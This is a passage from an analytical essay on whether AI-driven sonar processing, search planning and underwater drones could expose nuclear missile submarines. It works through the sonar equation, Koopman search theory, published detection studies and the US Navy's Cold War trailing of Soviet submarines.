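One of Alexander's pictures was little more than a brown rectangle, a close-up of the Mekong River in Thailand. o3 ranked the Mekong fourth among its guesses, partly because dams have recently made the river less brown. When Alexander told it that the picture dated from 2008, the Mekong moved to first place, though o3 still placed the picture more than a thousand miles from where it was taken. The better guess drew on the same pixels, plus the date and what o3 had learned about rivers and dams in training.

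None of this breaks the inequality, which covers only outputs computed from the recording alone. Buscemi (2016), in *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws*, describes the systems it applies to as "computationally isolated", meaning that they have no external memory to draw on. A trained model has a very large memory. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a version of the inequality that allows for this, in which processing can add at most K(q) bits, where K(q) is the length of the shortest description of the program q. That limit is very small for a program with a few lines of code but very loose for a model with billions of learned numbers, so how much the model can add depends in practice on what it has learned. It might have learned how captains usually patrol, but it can't have learned the result of a particular captain's coin toss.

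Bayes' rule shows how much such knowledge is worth:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the ocean example, the odds that a given cell holds a submarine are about 1 to 10,000. A contact multiplies those odds by 900 (the 90% detection rate divided by the one-in-a-thousand false-alarm rate), which gives the 8% probability found earlier. If the attacker learns that all ten submarines keep to a tenth of the area, the search covers 10,000 cells and produces nine real contacts and ten false ones. The share of real contacts rises from 8% to 47% with the same detector. If the knowledge is out of date, the attacker will search the wrong tenth.

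Prior knowledge of how submarines operate lets an attacker make do with fewer sensors today, but that knowledge had to be collected earlier with sensors or spies, perhaps over years of following submarines. It is most useful against a navy with regular habits, and a navy that suspects its habits are known can change them.

Weak sources combine by the same multiplication. Suppose the odds that a submarine is in a particular cell are 1 to 10,000, and each of ten sources triples them. No single source is worth acting on, but if their errors are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the probability to about 86%. An analyst who can read all ten kinds of data at once might find a submarine that ten separate specialists would each dismiss. But if all ten sources are reacting to the same passing whale, they are worth no more than one, and the probability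 is still around 0.03%. The result depends almost entirely on whether the errors are independent, which is hard to know.

Kenneth McPhillips and Robert Fagan of Raytheon, an American defence company, simulated the benefit and danger of combining sensor reports for the 1988 Naval Air Development Center proceedings. Two ships each took bearings on a target with a typical error of two degrees. Each ship alone had a poor estimate of the target's position, but their combined data put it about 74 kilometres away, with an estimated error of roughly 500 metres. McPhillips and Fagan then combined bearings the two ships had taken on different targets, and the program produced a position that looked very precise but was badly wrong. They considered this worse than failing to combine two reports of the same target, because a commander might fire at empty water. Adding sources makes such mismatches more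 likely because there are more contacts to pair up, and a defender can add decoys.

### Telling whether a sensor is near its limit

For a known kind of signal, engineers can measure how far a detection program falls short of the best possible one. They add a copy of a submarine's sound at different strengths to real recordings of empty sea and find the weakest signal that the program detects reliably. Then they repeat the test with an ideal detector that has the exact shape of the sound and a full statistical description of the noise. If the program needs a signal twice as strong as the ideal detector does, better analysis can at most halve the strength needed to detect that sound. For location, a navy can track its own submarines, whose positions it knows, and compare the errors with the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the error variance of any unbiased method using the same data.

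The calculated limit on what sensor data can reveal depends on what engineers count as noise. A standard calculation might treat the rumble of distant shipping as random. A program that recognised each freighter could estimate its sound and subtract it, and so exceed the calculated limit, which holds only for analysts who cannot tell the freighters apart. Such limits are only as accurate as the model used to calculate them, and a far better analyst would start by improving that model.

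If several unrelated methods all stop improving at the same error rate despite more training data and computing, they may have extracted all the useful information in the sensor data, or they may share a blind spot. Text encrypted with a good cipher looks like random noise in every statistical test until someone finds the key, and before o3 most people would have called a photograph of bare rocks uninformative. One better program would prove that the data contained more information than earlier methods extracted, but failed attempts, however many, only make this less likely.

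Even a careful test with added signals covers only the signature that the engineers thought to add. Such a test can show that a navy is extracting nearly all the information in the hum of a submarine's pumps, but the same recordings may contain another trace that nobody has looked for.

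## Detecting submarines by sound

Light, infrared and radar waves travel between a few centimetres and about 100 metres through seawater, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. Sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands.

*Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, a history by the American defence think tank CSBA, describes early exercises in which the US Navy found that passive sonar, which only listens, could pick up its own nuclear submarines at long range. The submarines made continuous noise because their reactors and steam plants never stopped running. The navy began to quiet its own submarines and laid a network of underwater microphones, the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), to detect Soviet ones.

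### The passive sonar equation

Engineers estimate how far a passive sonar can detect a submarine by adding up gains and losses in decibels (dB). A decibel is a logarithmic unit of ratio. Ten decibels is a factor of ten in power and 3 dB is about a factor of two, so engineers can add terms that they would otherwise have to multiply:

signal excess = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

When the signal excess is zero, the sonar detects the submarine about half the time. Above zero it does better, and below zero worse.

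| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source level (SL) | Strength of the submarine's sound one metre away | 120 dB |
| Transmission loss (TL) | Weakening of the sound on its way to the microphones | Grows with range |
| Ambient noise (NL) | Background from ships, wind, rain and animals | 75 dB |
| Array gain (AG) | Improvement from combining many microphones | 20 dB |
| Detection threshold (DT) | Signal-to-noise ratio the detector needs to keep false alarms acceptably rare | 5 dB |

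The 120 dB comes from an old Chinese claim, quoted by Stefanick, about China's Type 094 missile submarine. The other values are round numbers for illustration. Decibels in water use a different reference level from decibels in air, and 120 dB in water is about as intense as ordinary conversation. The array gain of 20 dB is what 100 microphones achieve in ideal conditions, because the submarine's sound adds up in step across them and the noise does not.

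With these values, the sonar can detect the submarine if the transmission loss is no more than 120 − 75 + 20 − 5 = 60 dB. The range at which the loss reaches 60 dB depends on how the sound spreads. In deep, uniform water it spreads as a sphere, and the loss is 20 log₁₀ r dB, where r is the range in metres, so the loss reaches 60 dB at 1 kilometre. If the surface and the seabed confine the sound beyond that range, it then spreads as a cylinder, and the loss increases by only 10 dB for each further tenfold increase in range.

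Suppose a better program gains 6 dB, so the sonar can tolerate 66 dB. The range doubles to 2 kilometres under spherical spreading and quadruples to 4 kilometres under cylindrical spreading. In general, a gain of G decibels multiplies the range by 10^(G/20) in the spherical case and 10^(G/10) in the cylindrical one.

| Extra gain | Range, spherical | Range, cylindrical | Fixed sensors needed to cover an area, spherical |
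|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dB | × 1.4 | × 2 | 50% |
| 6 dB | × 2 | × 4 | 25% |
| 10 dB | × 3.2 | × 10 | 10% |
| 20 dB | × 10 | × 100 | 1% |

The last column shows why a few decibels gained through better analysis can substitute for a lot of hardware. To gain the same 6 dB from equipment, a navy would need four times as many microphones in each array. It could also listen longer, but a detector that simply adds up energy would need about sixteen times the listening time, and the submarine would have moved by then.

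These multipliers are upper limits, because seawater also turns some of the sound into heat. At 100 hertz, a low hum, this absorption is negligible. At 10,000 hertz it weakens the sound by about 1 dB per kilometre, so a 6 dB gain would stretch a 20-kilometre range to only about 24 kilometres. The ocean also distorts sound as it travels, so the signal differs from one end of a long array to the other and changes within a few minutes. Stefanick points out that this effect, called loss of coherence, limits what a navy can gain from longer arrays and longer listening.

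### Layers, seabed and season

Sound bends towards water in which it travels more slowly. It travels faster in warmer water and under higher pressure. When the sun warms the surface, sound that starts out horizontal near the top curves down into the cooler water below. By Snell's law, the cosine of the sound's angle to the horizontal, divided by the speed of sound, stays constant along the path. If the speed falls from 1,520 to 1,500 metres per second, sound that started out horizontal ends up descending at about 9 degrees, or 160 metres per kilometre.

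Beyond a certain distance, little sound from a source near the surface reaches shallow depths. A ship's hull sonar can miss a submarine in this "shadow zone" even when it is quite close. Further down, rising pressure speeds the sound up again, which bends it back towards the surface. In deep oceans this creates a channel that traps sound and carries it very long distances, which is why SOSUS could work.

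In shallow water, sound repeatedly hits the bottom. Mud absorbs much of it, rock reflects it, and slopes redirect it. Stefanick cites measurements off Hainan Island, where China bases its missile submarines, in which small changes in direction changed transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. Under spherical spreading, that difference is equivalent to changing the range by a factor of 10 to 30.

Noise varies nearly as much. In the deep central South China Sea, it can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. Sound carries better there in summer, but this also brings in more noise from distant ships, which are more numerous then. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, growing ship traffic has recently raised the noise by about 10 dB per decade. Under spherical spreading, a 10 dB rise would cut a sonar's range to about a third if nothing else changed.

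Climate change may also shorten detection ranges. *Climate Change and Military Power* compared simulations of how sound travels in six sea areas in 1970–1999 and 2070–2099. Transmission loss, the weakening of sound with distance, rose considerably in the North Atlantic beyond the Bay of Biscay and moderately in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea. It did not rise significantly in the South China Sea.

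Greater intelligence could help an attacker exploit variation this large. An attacker who knew exactly which paths carried sound well could put microphones there, and might gain more than from any improvement in the detector. But finding those paths requires instruments to take up-to-date temperature readings and survey the seabed in detail. China can collect this data off Hainan far more easily than the United States can, and a Chinese captain can use the same knowledge to stay on paths that carry sound poorly.

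### The Miyako Strait

The Miyako Strait, between Okinawa and Miyako Island, is the main route from the East China Sea to the open Pacific. A Chinese study published in 2021, which Stefanick quotes, calculated how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines there. The study covered a SOSUS array on the seabed and the SQR-19, a line of microphones that a ship tows. Each can detect broadband noise, which is spread over many frequencies, or narrowband tones, which are the steady notes that rotating machinery makes.

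| | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed array, broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed array, narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Seabed array, broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Seabed array, narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

The strait is about 250 kilometres wide. If every seabed array could detect a slow submarine at 63 kilometres, two would just about span it. At the worst-case range of 5 kilometres, it would take 25. Improving the processing by 6 dB would double that range and cut the number to 13.

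One side calculated these figures for the other side's equipment, so the exact values deserve little trust. The spread within each row is more informative. Stefanick attributes it to uncertainty about noise and transmission loss, and the difference between 5 and 52 kilometres corresponds to about 20 dB under spherical spreading. A planner who cannot predict acoustic conditions in the water that accurately does not know whether the barrier has gaps. The submarine's speed, which its captain chooses, also matters a great deal.

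### Quieter submarines and louder sonar

Each decibel that shipbuilders cut from a submarine's noise cancels a decibel gained through better analysis. They mount machinery so that its vibrations do not reach the hull, and they shape propellers to make less noise. Stefanick judges that sonar processing is unlikely to keep up with quieting, and that passive detection ranges are shrinking for all submarines. Quieting also has diminishing returns, because once a submarine is quiet enough compared with the sea around it, further reductions make little practical difference.

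American missile submarines are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, and Russia's newest may be getting close. Estimates for China's differ. A 2009 comparison by US naval intelligence rated the Type 094 as easier to detect than an older class of Russian attack submarine, while the Chinese source with the 120 dB figure rated it equal to the American Los Angeles class. Even if the American assessment was right, the US Navy cannot necessarily count on finding Chinese missile submarines. James Fanell, a retired navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began.

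In 2009 two missile submarines with modern sonar, Britain's HMS *Vanguard* and France's *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic. The accident illustrates how quiet such submarines are at patrol speed, although the two belonged to allies and were not hunting each other. A large seabed array might have done better than their sonar. Submarines built for hunting can also collide by accident, as the American attack submarine USS *Baton Rouge* did with a Russian one off Murmansk in 1992.

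Active sonar can detect even a quiet submarine because it sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. The sound loses strength on both legs of the trip, so under spherical spreading, doubling the range takes a 12 dB improvement, compared with 6 dB for passive sonar. The submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect an echo. An attacker that uses active sonar in a defended bastion therefore reveals itself, while the navy defending the bastion can use it fairly freely.

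### What better processing has gained so far

Few published studies measure the detection range gained from better processing. *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (Bossér, Lundberg Nordenvaad and colleagues, 2024) compares two programs on the same recordings. The standard program adds up the energy arriving from each direction, marks the peaks that stand out and joins them into tracks. The new one, a track-before-detect method, works from the raw data instead of from marked peaks. It also learns the local background noise, filters out the predictable part and allows for sudden loud bursts.

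In simulations, the new program detected targets 4 dB fainter than the standard one could. In a sea trial, it raised the detection distance from 250 to 390 metres, a factor of 1.56. This is consistent with the simulations, since a 4 dB gain should multiply the range by 1.58 under spherical spreading. Bossér and colleagues put the theoretical gain from tracking before detecting at about 6 dB, so this technique may yield only about 2 dB more.

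Covering the 3 million square kilometres where Russian missile submarines probably patrol would take about 9,500 fixed sensors that each reach 10 kilometres, even with no overlap. The program's 4 dB gain would cut that to about 3,800, but the attacker would still have to place and maintain them in waters that Russia defends.

Bossér and colleagues used statistical models rather than the neural networks behind most recent AI. Neural networks may help most with patterns that are hard to express as a formula. Sonar operators look for machinery tones on a lofargram, a plot of frequency against time on which a steady tone appears as a straight line. Averaging for long enough will bring out any straight line, however faint, but real tones waver, so averaging smears them. *DeepLofargram* (2019) trained an image-recognition network to detect faint, wavering lines and trace them.

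A more ambitious system connects a large language model to a sonar array. In *From Signals to Evidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the model the processed sound along with information such as water temperature profiles and seabed charts. The model assesses whether a target is present and writes a report with the bearing, range, tones and its confidence in each. They report reliable detection and accurate bearings, but they trained the system on simulated sound. A simulator contains only the effects its designers know about, so good results in simulation do not show how the system would perform against a real submarine at sea.

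*Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* gives a reason to doubt that programs can reliably identify vessels in new recordings. This 2026 study trained small neural networks to tell types of ship apart, using recordings from the DeepShip collection. No recording supplied clips for both training and testing. On unseen recordings, the networks scored between 0.63 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a similar test repeated with different splits of the data showed the same difficulty. A program can learn to recognize the microphone and the water conditions on a particular day instead of the ship. These networks had only about 150,000 adjustable numbers each, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger one might do much better. But missile submarines would probably be harder to identify, because they are far quieter than surface ships and researchers have many fewer recordings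 of them.

Deep learning has also improved active sonar, although the sonar's pulse still gives away the sender. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the network in *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) found 89.5% of targets. At 0 dB, where signal and noise are equally strong, it outperformed two older kinds of network, whose results dropped considerably.

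Navies are already using AI to reduce the workload of their sonar crews. At a multinational exercise near Hawaii in July 2026, US Navy helicopters dropped listening buoys and analysed the sound with SensorMAX, a program from the arms company Lockheed Martin. The company says operators on the ground could label a new sound, retrain the program in under five minutes and send the update to the helicopter. It also says a crew could monitor eight buoys at once, twice as many as before (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). If crews' attention was the limit, one helicopter can now monitor as many buoys as two could before, but monitoring more buoys does not increase each buoy's range.

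### Will the oceans become transparent?

Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, surveyed the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) concludes that only one of them, AI processing of passive sonar, can improve detection, and only incrementally. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. He made order-of-magnitude estimates for each technology and judged AI by what programs have achieved in the unclassified literature, according to the abstract of his seminar *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*.

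The 4 dB that Bossér and colleagues gained fits his description. But his evidence on AI covers only what researchers have built so far, and navies keep their best recordings and programs secret. A far more capable AI might find a better detector, and the sonar equation does not rule that out. But extending a detection range from 5 to 50 kilometres would take 20 dB under spherical spreading, five times the decibels that Bossér and colleagues gained, and the recordings would have to contain that much unused information.

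In an article republished by Asia Times, David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, predicts that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. AI would combine faint traces from many sources, learn how submarines behave and forecast where they will go. He concedes that temperature layers, salinity and the seabed make the algorithms less reliable, but argues that these problems diminish as models and computers improve.

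He is partly right about the obstacles, since a better model of the water does recover some of the signal that the ocean distorts. However, his forecast also needs swarms of hundreds of robot vessels, new satellites and magnetic sensors, and seabed cables that also work as microphones. If all that happened, AI would have made a huge amount of new hardware useful rather than replaced it. The same applies to a Chinese claim that an AI system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. According to a separate Asia Times article, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would take several layers of connected active and passive sensors. It would presumably also take plenty of data on what the target submarines sound like.

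*AI below the waterline* (2026), a September Brookings report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, argues that the laws of physics "for now" keep the seas far from transparent. Their objection is largely that underwater sensors are hard to connect. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs" of linked devices, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Jones told Newsweek that underwater drones face "basic problems of physics that limit how far, how fast, and how much" they can communicate (O'Connor 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*).

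An underwater drone can collect sound much faster than it can send it. An array of 100 microphones, each sampled 2,000 times a second at 16 bits, produces 3.2 million bits a second. Radio does not get through the water, and a good acoustic modem sends perhaps 10,000 bits a second over a few kilometres, so a drone would need more than five minutes to send one second of raw sound. A fixed array can use a cable to shore, but a drone far from home cannot. A more intelligent program on board would help by picking out the most revealing fragments and sending only those, which would lose less information than sending a bare contact report. But the drone would still have to transmit the fragments, and the defender might detect the transmission.

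## Searching an ocean and keeping track of what is found

A sonar that can detect a submarine 5 kilometres away covers about 80 square kilometres. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. An attacker without enough sensors to cover that area has to move the ones it has. During the Second World War, Bernard Koopman, a mathematician working for the US Navy, calculated how long such a search takes. Rescue services still rely on his work, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains it for people who plan searches for survivors.

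### The random-search formula

Koopman's formula gives the chance P of finding a submarine within a time t:

P = 1 − e^(−vWt/A)

Here v is the searcher's speed and A is the area in which the submarine may be. W is the sweep width, the width of the strip that the moving sensor effectively searches. For a sonar that detects every submarine within its range on both sides, W is twice that range. The coverage, vWt/A, is the total area swept divided by the area to be searched.

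The formula comes from dividing the search into n short legs, each of which sweeps an area of vWt/n. If the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area A, each leg has a probability vWt/(nA) of finding it. If the submarine's movements make the outcome of each leg independent of the others, the chance that all n legs miss is (1 − vWt/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches e^(−vWt/A) as the legs get shorter.

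Suppose one searcher is looking for a submarine in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, travelling at 18.5 kilometres an hour with a sweep width of 10 kilometres. It sweeps 185 square kilometres an hour and needs about six years to sweep an area equal to the whole zone. Its chance of having found the submarine by then is only 63%, because it searches some water more than once and the submarine may move into water it has already searched. Reaching a 95% chance takes three times as long, about 18 years. A hundred searchers would need about 67 days to reach the same 95% chance.

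If the submarine stayed still, the hundred searchers could work in parallel lines and be certain to find it in 23 days. Against a slow target in an unknown place, perfect coordination can therefore save at most about two-thirds of the time an uncoordinated search needs for a 95% chance of finding it.

Stefanick applies the formula to a bastion of 3 million square kilometres, in which ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines. His assumptions favour the attackers. Each missile submarine keeps to its own fifth of the bastion, the Americans know the boundaries, and nobody interferes with them. They detect everything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms, while moving at 10 kilometres an hour to stay quiet. Even so, they need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding any particular submarine, which gives a 77% chance of finding all five. After 60 days, they have about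 a 10% chance of having found all five.

### Trading detection range for searchers

With N searchers, the coverage becomes NvWt/A, so a larger W can make up for a smaller N. Doubling the detection range halves the number of searchers needed. The saving is smaller than for fixed sensors because they cover circles instead of strips. In Stefanick's bastion, doubling the range would raise the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days from 10% to about 45%.

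The table shows how many searchers are needed for a 95% chance of finding one submarine in the same 10 million square kilometres. The gains in decibels assume spherical spreading.

| Sweep width | Gain in sonar performance | Searchers needed, 30 days | Searchers needed, 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | None | 225 | 6,747 |
| 20 km | 6 dB | 113 | 3,374 |
| 40 km | 12 dB | 57 | 1,687 |
| 100 km | 20 dB | 23 | 675 |

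The published gain described earlier, 4 dB, would reduce the number of search vessels an attacker needs from 225 to about 142. If the attacker's recordings contained 20 dB of unused information, 23 vessels could be enough, and analysis would replace most of the vessels.

Past a certain point, longer detection range no longer reduces the number of vessels an attacker needs. A disarming strike requires knowing the position of every submarine at the same time, so the attacker must either find them all within about a day or follow each one after finding it. Following ten submarines takes at least ten vessels, however good their sonar is.

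Speed is hard to increase because a faster vessel makes more noise, which reduces its sweep width and helps the other side hear it. Aircraft avoid this problem, but they have to drop buoys or lower a sonar into the water, and they can't stay for long.

Endurance limits small vehicles most. *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz's (2026) testimony to a US congressional commission, gives the range of Ghost Shark, an Australian underwater drone, as 1,600 kilometres. With a 10-kilometre sweep width, it could search 16,000 square kilometres before running out of energy. A 95% chance of finding a submarine in the 10 million square kilometres would take about 1,900 trips, even if the drones used none of their range travelling to and from the search area.

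### What better planning adds

Koopman's formula assumes that the attacker has no idea where in the area the submarine is. Usually the attacker has some idea, and Bayesian search uses it. The planner divides the ocean into cells, estimates the probability that the submarine is in each one, and sends searchers to the most promising cells. If they search a cell and find nothing, the planner lowers its probability and raises the others. If the cell's probability was p and the sensor had a probability d of detecting a submarine there, the new probability is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

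Suppose an analyst of past patrols concludes that there is an 80% chance that the submarine is keeping to a particular fifth of the 10 million square kilometres. Koopman also worked out the best way to divide the effort. The searchers start where the probability is densest and spread out only when continued failure has made the rest of the ocean equally promising. For the hundred searchers, this gives:

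| Chance of finding the submarine | Days without the prediction | Days with it |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 23 | 7 |
| 95% | 67 | 49 |
| 99% | 104 | 85 |

The prediction cuts the time needed for a 63% chance of finding the submarine by more than two-thirds, but the time needed for a 99% chance by less than a fifth. To reach 99%, the searchers must also comb the other four-fifths of the ocean in case the submarine is somewhere unusual. Patrol prediction is therefore much more useful to a navy that wants to find some submarines than to one that must find them all.

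A search guided by a wrong prediction can do worse than one that uses no prediction. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes the chance of success a planner calculates from the true chance. After 23 days, the planner in this example would believe there was an 84% chance of having found the submarine. If the submarine was equally likely to be anywhere, the true chance would be 48%, below the 63% for a search that ignored the prediction. The paper proves that the true chance still approaches certainty as the search continues, but only for targets that stay still. A head of government deciding whether to attack would see only the planner's number.

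Better scheduling alone would improve the search little. According to INFORMS's *Search Theory Search research*, the operations researchers Brown, Washburn and Stone developed optimal plans for finding moving targets around 1980. Brown's method improves a plan in repeated passes, and Washburn found a way to calculate how far a plan could still be from the best possible one. A few passes usually bring a plan close to the best. There may be more to gain with mixed fleets. Lejeune, Royset and Ma, in *Multi-agent search for a moving and camouflaging target*, plan for searchers that differ in speed, endurance and detection ability. But most of what a superior intelligence could add would have to come from better estimates of where submarines go, and captains can keep those estimates imprecise by choosing courses at random.

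### After the first contact

A submarine's position goes out of date as soon as contact ends. Morse (1977), in *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem*, considers a searcher who arrives some time T₀ after a contact. If the submarine's top speed is u, then after a further time t it could be anywhere in a circle of area πu²(T₀ + t)². The searcher has swept vWt, so the share of the circle covered is

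vWt / πu²(T₀ + t)².

This share is largest when t = T₀, at vW/(4πu²T₀). After that, the circle grows proportionally faster than the area swept. A well-planned spiral outward from the point of contact does somewhat better, but Morse finds that searching for longer than the original delay still adds little.

Faster analysis can make the search for a submarine much more effective. Suppose a patrol aircraft can sweep 2,000 square kilometres an hour and the submarine can move at 10 kilometres an hour. If analysts on shore take four hours to confirm a faint contact and the flight takes two, the aircraft can cover at most 27% of the circle the submarine could have reached. If a program confirmed the contact at once, the delay would fall from six hours to two and the share would rise to 80%. Without the program, the navy would need three aircraft to do as well. Only a faster or closer aircraft could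 shorten the two-hour flight.

After finding a submarine, the attacker can avoid searching again by trailing it, which means following it closely and continuously. Passive sonar makes this difficult because it gives mainly a direction. A sound whose bearing changes slowly may come from a slow submarine nearby or a fast one far away. The follower can work out the distance R by changing course, because adding a sideways speed s makes the bearing change faster by s/R. If s is 10 kilometres an hour, the difference is about one degree a minute for a submarine 10 kilometres away and half a degree a minute for one 20 kilometres away.

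If each bearing is accurate only to about a degree, the follower needs several minutes of listening to tell those two distances apart, and a turn by the submarine spoils the measurement. A better program could work out the distance from fewer bearings, but the follower would still have to manoeuvre quietly while keeping up, which takes more speed than staying behind. Stefanick concludes that a follower without an advantage in either speed or quietness cannot rely on bearings alone to trail a submarine secretly for long. Several followers could compare bearings, but they would have to communicate, and the submarine might hear them.

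An attacker could avoid all of this by attaching a tag to the submarine's hull that reported its position. Stefanick thinks this is very unlikely to work, because any signal strong enough to reach the attacker could also reach the defender, who can inspect the hull in port.

### Underwater drones as trackers

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV), or underwater drone, costs much less than an attack submarine and puts no crew at risk. An attacker with enough of them could perhaps assign one to follow each missile submarine. The table gives Horowitz's figures for three large types, with the last column calculated from his speeds and ranges.

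| | Length | Speed | Range | Days of travel at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m | 13 km/h | 1,600 km | 5 |
| Orca (United States) | 26 m | 15 km/h | 12,000 km | 33 |
| Largest Chinese designs | 40 m | 37 km/h (claimed) | 18,500 km | 21 |

The last column is probably generous, because makers tend to quote a vehicle's top speed alongside its range at a lower speed. Stefanick cites a study from China's Dalian Naval Academy of an American drone fitted with an improved power source. It could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which would take more than 12 days, but only 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, which would use up its energy in 30 hours. A nuclear submarine can go fast for as long as its captain likes, so a captain who suspected a drone was following could outrun it by sprinting for a day.

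Few of the large drones are in service. China was testing both of its 40-metre designs in the South China Sea in late 2025. O'Connor reports that the Orca is about five years late, and quotes Bruce Jones of Brookings as saying that the United States has no major operational programme for large underwater drones. Jones adds there is no real way to know whether the types China has displayed are operational.

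Drones could work in relays, each taking over when the last one ran low on energy. Stefanick calculates how many this would take against American submarines in 10 million square kilometres. He assumes that a drone can call its replacement from 10 kilometres away, which he considers optimistic for a covert signal. With one drone waiting in every 10-by-10-kilometre square, the attacker would need about 100,000, plus many more in transit and repair. Using drones that can travel farther would not reduce this number, because it depends on how far they can communicate.

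Stefanick's total depends heavily on the assumption that the drones signal through the water. If a drone could instead release a small buoy that sent a short radio message to a satellite, its replacement could set out from several hundred kilometres away, and hundreds of drones might be enough. But the radio message could give the drone away, and the replacement would need further updates as the submarine moved. Each drone would also still have to hear one of the world's quietest submarines over the noise of its own machinery. A larger hull leaves room for better quieting but has more drag, which shortens endurance. A small reactor would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick expects such a drone to cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

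Of the limits on drones, AI most directly addresses autonomy. A drone far from home has to deal with currents, fishing nets and decoys on its own, and Stefanick, writing in early 2025, expected the necessary software to mature slowly. AI has advanced quickly since then, so this may be the first obstacle to disappear, but better software would not improve a drone's battery or microphones. Horowitz expects Chinese drones to become a serious threat in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait but, like Jones, doubts that AI will make whole oceans transparent.

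### The American trailing of Soviet submarines

In the 1980s the US Navy did much of what these calculations make look hard. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how it kept track of Soviet missile submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, told interviewers that his intelligence officer could tell individual Soviet submarines apart by hull number. The fleet could therefore account for all of them and knew the location of each one, whether it was docked or on patrol. Those at sea had an American attack submarine assigned to them. Jeremiah said he felt comfortable that the navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet force at very short notice, in almost any circumstances.

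If he was right, most of the missile submarines in one ocean were no longer hidden, though their owners still relied on them, and the Americans had found them using computers far weaker than a modern phone. The claim is one commander's recollection, and nobody tested it in war. Ford and Rosenberg also drew on an official study by naval intelligence analysts, who had reason to view their own profession favorably. But other senior officers gave Ford and Rosenberg similar accounts, and the navy had built its war plans around the ability to threaten these submarines.

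Much of the success came from analysis. From 1970 the navy set up a network of centres that combined sonar contacts, intercepted signals, satellite images and shipping reports into one current picture. Analysts compared each new movement with large databases of earlier ones. In records from the period, the navy complained that information was growing faster than the tools for processing it and that analysts urgently needed automation. Better software would probably have extracted more information from the sensors the navy already had.

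Analysts also worked out where to look. Many American admirals assumed that the Soviet navy would come out to fight for the Atlantic shipping lanes, as they would have done in its place. Robert Herrick's 1968 study of Soviet naval strategy described a mainly defensive navy. In the 1970s, researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses, working largely from published Soviet writings, concluded that the Soviets would keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home. The US Navy accepted this only after secret sources confirmed it around 1980. A more persuasive reading of public documents could have redirected its planning years earlier, without new hardware.

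A good cue can substitute for many submarines by narrowing the area to be searched. By a rough calculation, an attack submarine with Stefanick's 20-kilometre sweep width and speed of 10 kilometres an hour needs 3,000 hours to sweep 600,000 square kilometres once. If analysts can narrow the area to 10,000 square kilometres, it needs 50 hours. Without their cue, sweeping the whole area in 50 hours would take 60 such submarines.

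But most of those cues came from sound. Ford and Rosenberg report that satellites recorded submarines leaving and returning to port, while acoustic sensors, mainly seabed and towed arrays, supplied the vast majority of the information about them in between. The arrays could detect Soviet submarines because they were noisy. American attack submarines were much quieter and fast enough to follow them, and the United States had 96 in 1985, compared with about 50 in 2022.

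The Soviet Union, by comparison, had some seabed microphones, satellites and listening ships, but according to a 1982 American intelligence estimate, it could not find American missile submarines in the open ocean or keep track of one it came across by chance. Ford and Rosenberg attribute this largely to the Soviet Union's weaker system for combining intelligence. However, Soviet sensors also had to detect far quieter submarines from worse positions than American sensors did, so the comparison does not show how much each cause contributed.

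Since then, computers and signal processing have improved enormously, and the US Navy has had decades to refine its methods. If analysis had been the main reason for its success, trailing submarines should have become easier. But Stefanick thinks the old acoustic advantage is very unlikely to return against either Russia or China, because their submarines have become quieter. The public record is inconclusive, since a navy that could still follow every submarine would keep that secret. It does suggest that analysis made the sounds American microphones picked up far more useful, but could not make up for sounds they could no longer detect.

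China's force is a more promising target than Russia's because it has only six missile submarines and they are probably louder. James Fanell, a retired intelligence officer, argued to Congress that the US Navy should follow each one from the moment it leaves port, which would avoid the need to search the ocean. If it takes about three attack submarines to keep one on station, allowing for transit and repairs, following four Chinese boats would occupy 12 of the roughly 25 US attack submarines in the Pacific. In a war over Taiwan, the navy would want the same submarines to sink ships and protect its carriers. Better sonar processing would let each submarine follow from further back, with less risk of being heard or of losing its target in a turn.

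## Mobile launchers and the gaps between satellite passes

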